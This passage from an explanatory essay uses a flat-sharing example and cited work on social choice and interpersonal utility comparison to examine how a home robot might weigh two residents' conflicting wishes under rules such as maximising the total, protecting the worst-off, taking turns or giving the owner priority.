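Suppose the robot has three options, and we can put Maya's and Tom's satisfaction on a common scale:

| | Vacuum now | Sweep the kitchen quietly | Stay quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Tom | 1 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Worse-off person | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0 |

Four reasonable rules lead to three different actions:

| Rule | Robot's action | What the robot needs to know | What it compares between people |
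|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the total | Vacuum | How much each person gains or loses | Gains and losses |
| Protect the worst-off | Sweep | How well off each person would be | Levels of satisfaction |
| Take turns (Maya chose last time) | Vacuum | Whose turn it is and what they want | Nothing |
| Give the owner priority (Maya owns the robot) | Stay quiet | Who the owner is and what they want | Nothing |

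The first two rules depend on putting everyone's numbers on a common scale, which is hard to justify. If we double all of Maya's numbers, she still ranks the options in the same order, but staying quiet now has the highest total, at 2.0. If we instead subtract 0.6 from each of her original numbers, perhaps because she is exhausted whatever the robot does, vacuuming still has the highest total, but the robot would now have to stay quiet to protect the worst-off person.

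The robot can't learn from pairwise comparisons which of these versions is right. A person's answers determine their rewards only relative to their own other rewards, so they provide no basis for deciding who is worse off. The estimated gaps between rewards also depend on how consistently a person answers, so Maya may seem to care more than Tom just because she answered more carefully. The tests of PREC avoided this problem by defining all thirty users' satisfaction on the same scale.

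Some economists think the problem has no solution. The essay *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* describes most of them as following Lionel Robbins, who argued in the 1930s that nobody can see into another person's mind. The essay defends comparisons between people, and everyday life gives that view some support. Most flatmates would agree that losing a day's sleep after a night shift is worse than having crumbs on the floor for a few hours. A robot could act on a difference that clear, but it would be much less reliable if both residents had serious reasons.

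Refusing to compare people's well-being also limits how a robot can combine their wishes. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) summarises Kenneth Arrow's theorem, which covers rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. No such rule can always respect unanimous preferences, rank two options without regard to a third, and avoid making one person a dictator. Giving the owner priority meets the first two conditions but makes the owner the dictator, and taking turns makes each person the dictator in turn. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, argue that the most promising way around this result is to use richer information that allows comparisons between people.

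A common shortcut is to rescale everyone's preferences to the same size. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method that rescales each stakeholder's weights this way, averages them and treats the result as maximising total welfare. But equal scaling assumes that everyone cares equally strongly. If we set each flatmate's worst option to 0 and best to 1, vacuuming and staying quiet tie with a total of 1.0 each. This happens whenever one person's best option is the other's worst, however much more one of them has at stake. *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (2026) shows that several well-known ways of combining preferences amount to adding up utilities, and differ only in the unit they use.

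Taking turns avoids the need for a common unit, but some turns can be worth much more than others. Maya might get her turn on a day when she is out anyway and miss it on the morning after a night shift. The flatmates could reduce this problem by saving turns for the days that matter most to them. Each person would then only have to compare their own days. The robot would still need to decide what counts as one turn, since an hour of vacuuming is not equivalent to a whole day of silence.

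Priority by role or ownership is the easiest rule to program. *COMMET* (2025) describes a home robot that treats a command from another person during its task as a conflict. A language model then chooses a response based on the user's learned preferences, so Maya's request would count only as far as Tom's preferences allow. Roles can be a better basis for priority than ownership when one person has relevant expertise. Civit and colleagues note that a caregiver's arguments about health may deserve higher base scores, but they warn that this could reduce the care recipient's autonomy.

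### Who chooses the rule

The robot can't choose between these rules just by collecting more preference data. It could ask the flatmates which rule they want, but Tom might vote for the highest total and Maya for the owner's priority, and the robot would then need another rule to settle the disagreement. Even if they agreed on a rule, following it would rest on the moral view that residents should decide such things for themselves.

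*A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) argues that a group decision can also take account of factors other than people's preferences. In the flat, these might include the building's quiet hours or a medical need for a dust-free room. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) argues that social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions, makes the moral assumptions behind rules for group decisions easier to see and compare. People still have to decide which assumptions to accept.

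For two adults who share a flat, the fairest time to decide how a robot should handle their conflicting wishes is probably before the next conflict, when neither knows who will need quiet and who will have guests. Each of them then has a reason to accept a rule that will sometimes go against them. A manufacturer that ships a robot with a fixed default takes this decision away from them, often without telling them. If a resident is a small child or has severe dementia, somebody else will have to choose for them, and that person may have a competing interest, such as wanting the robot to vacuum when the resident needs quiet.
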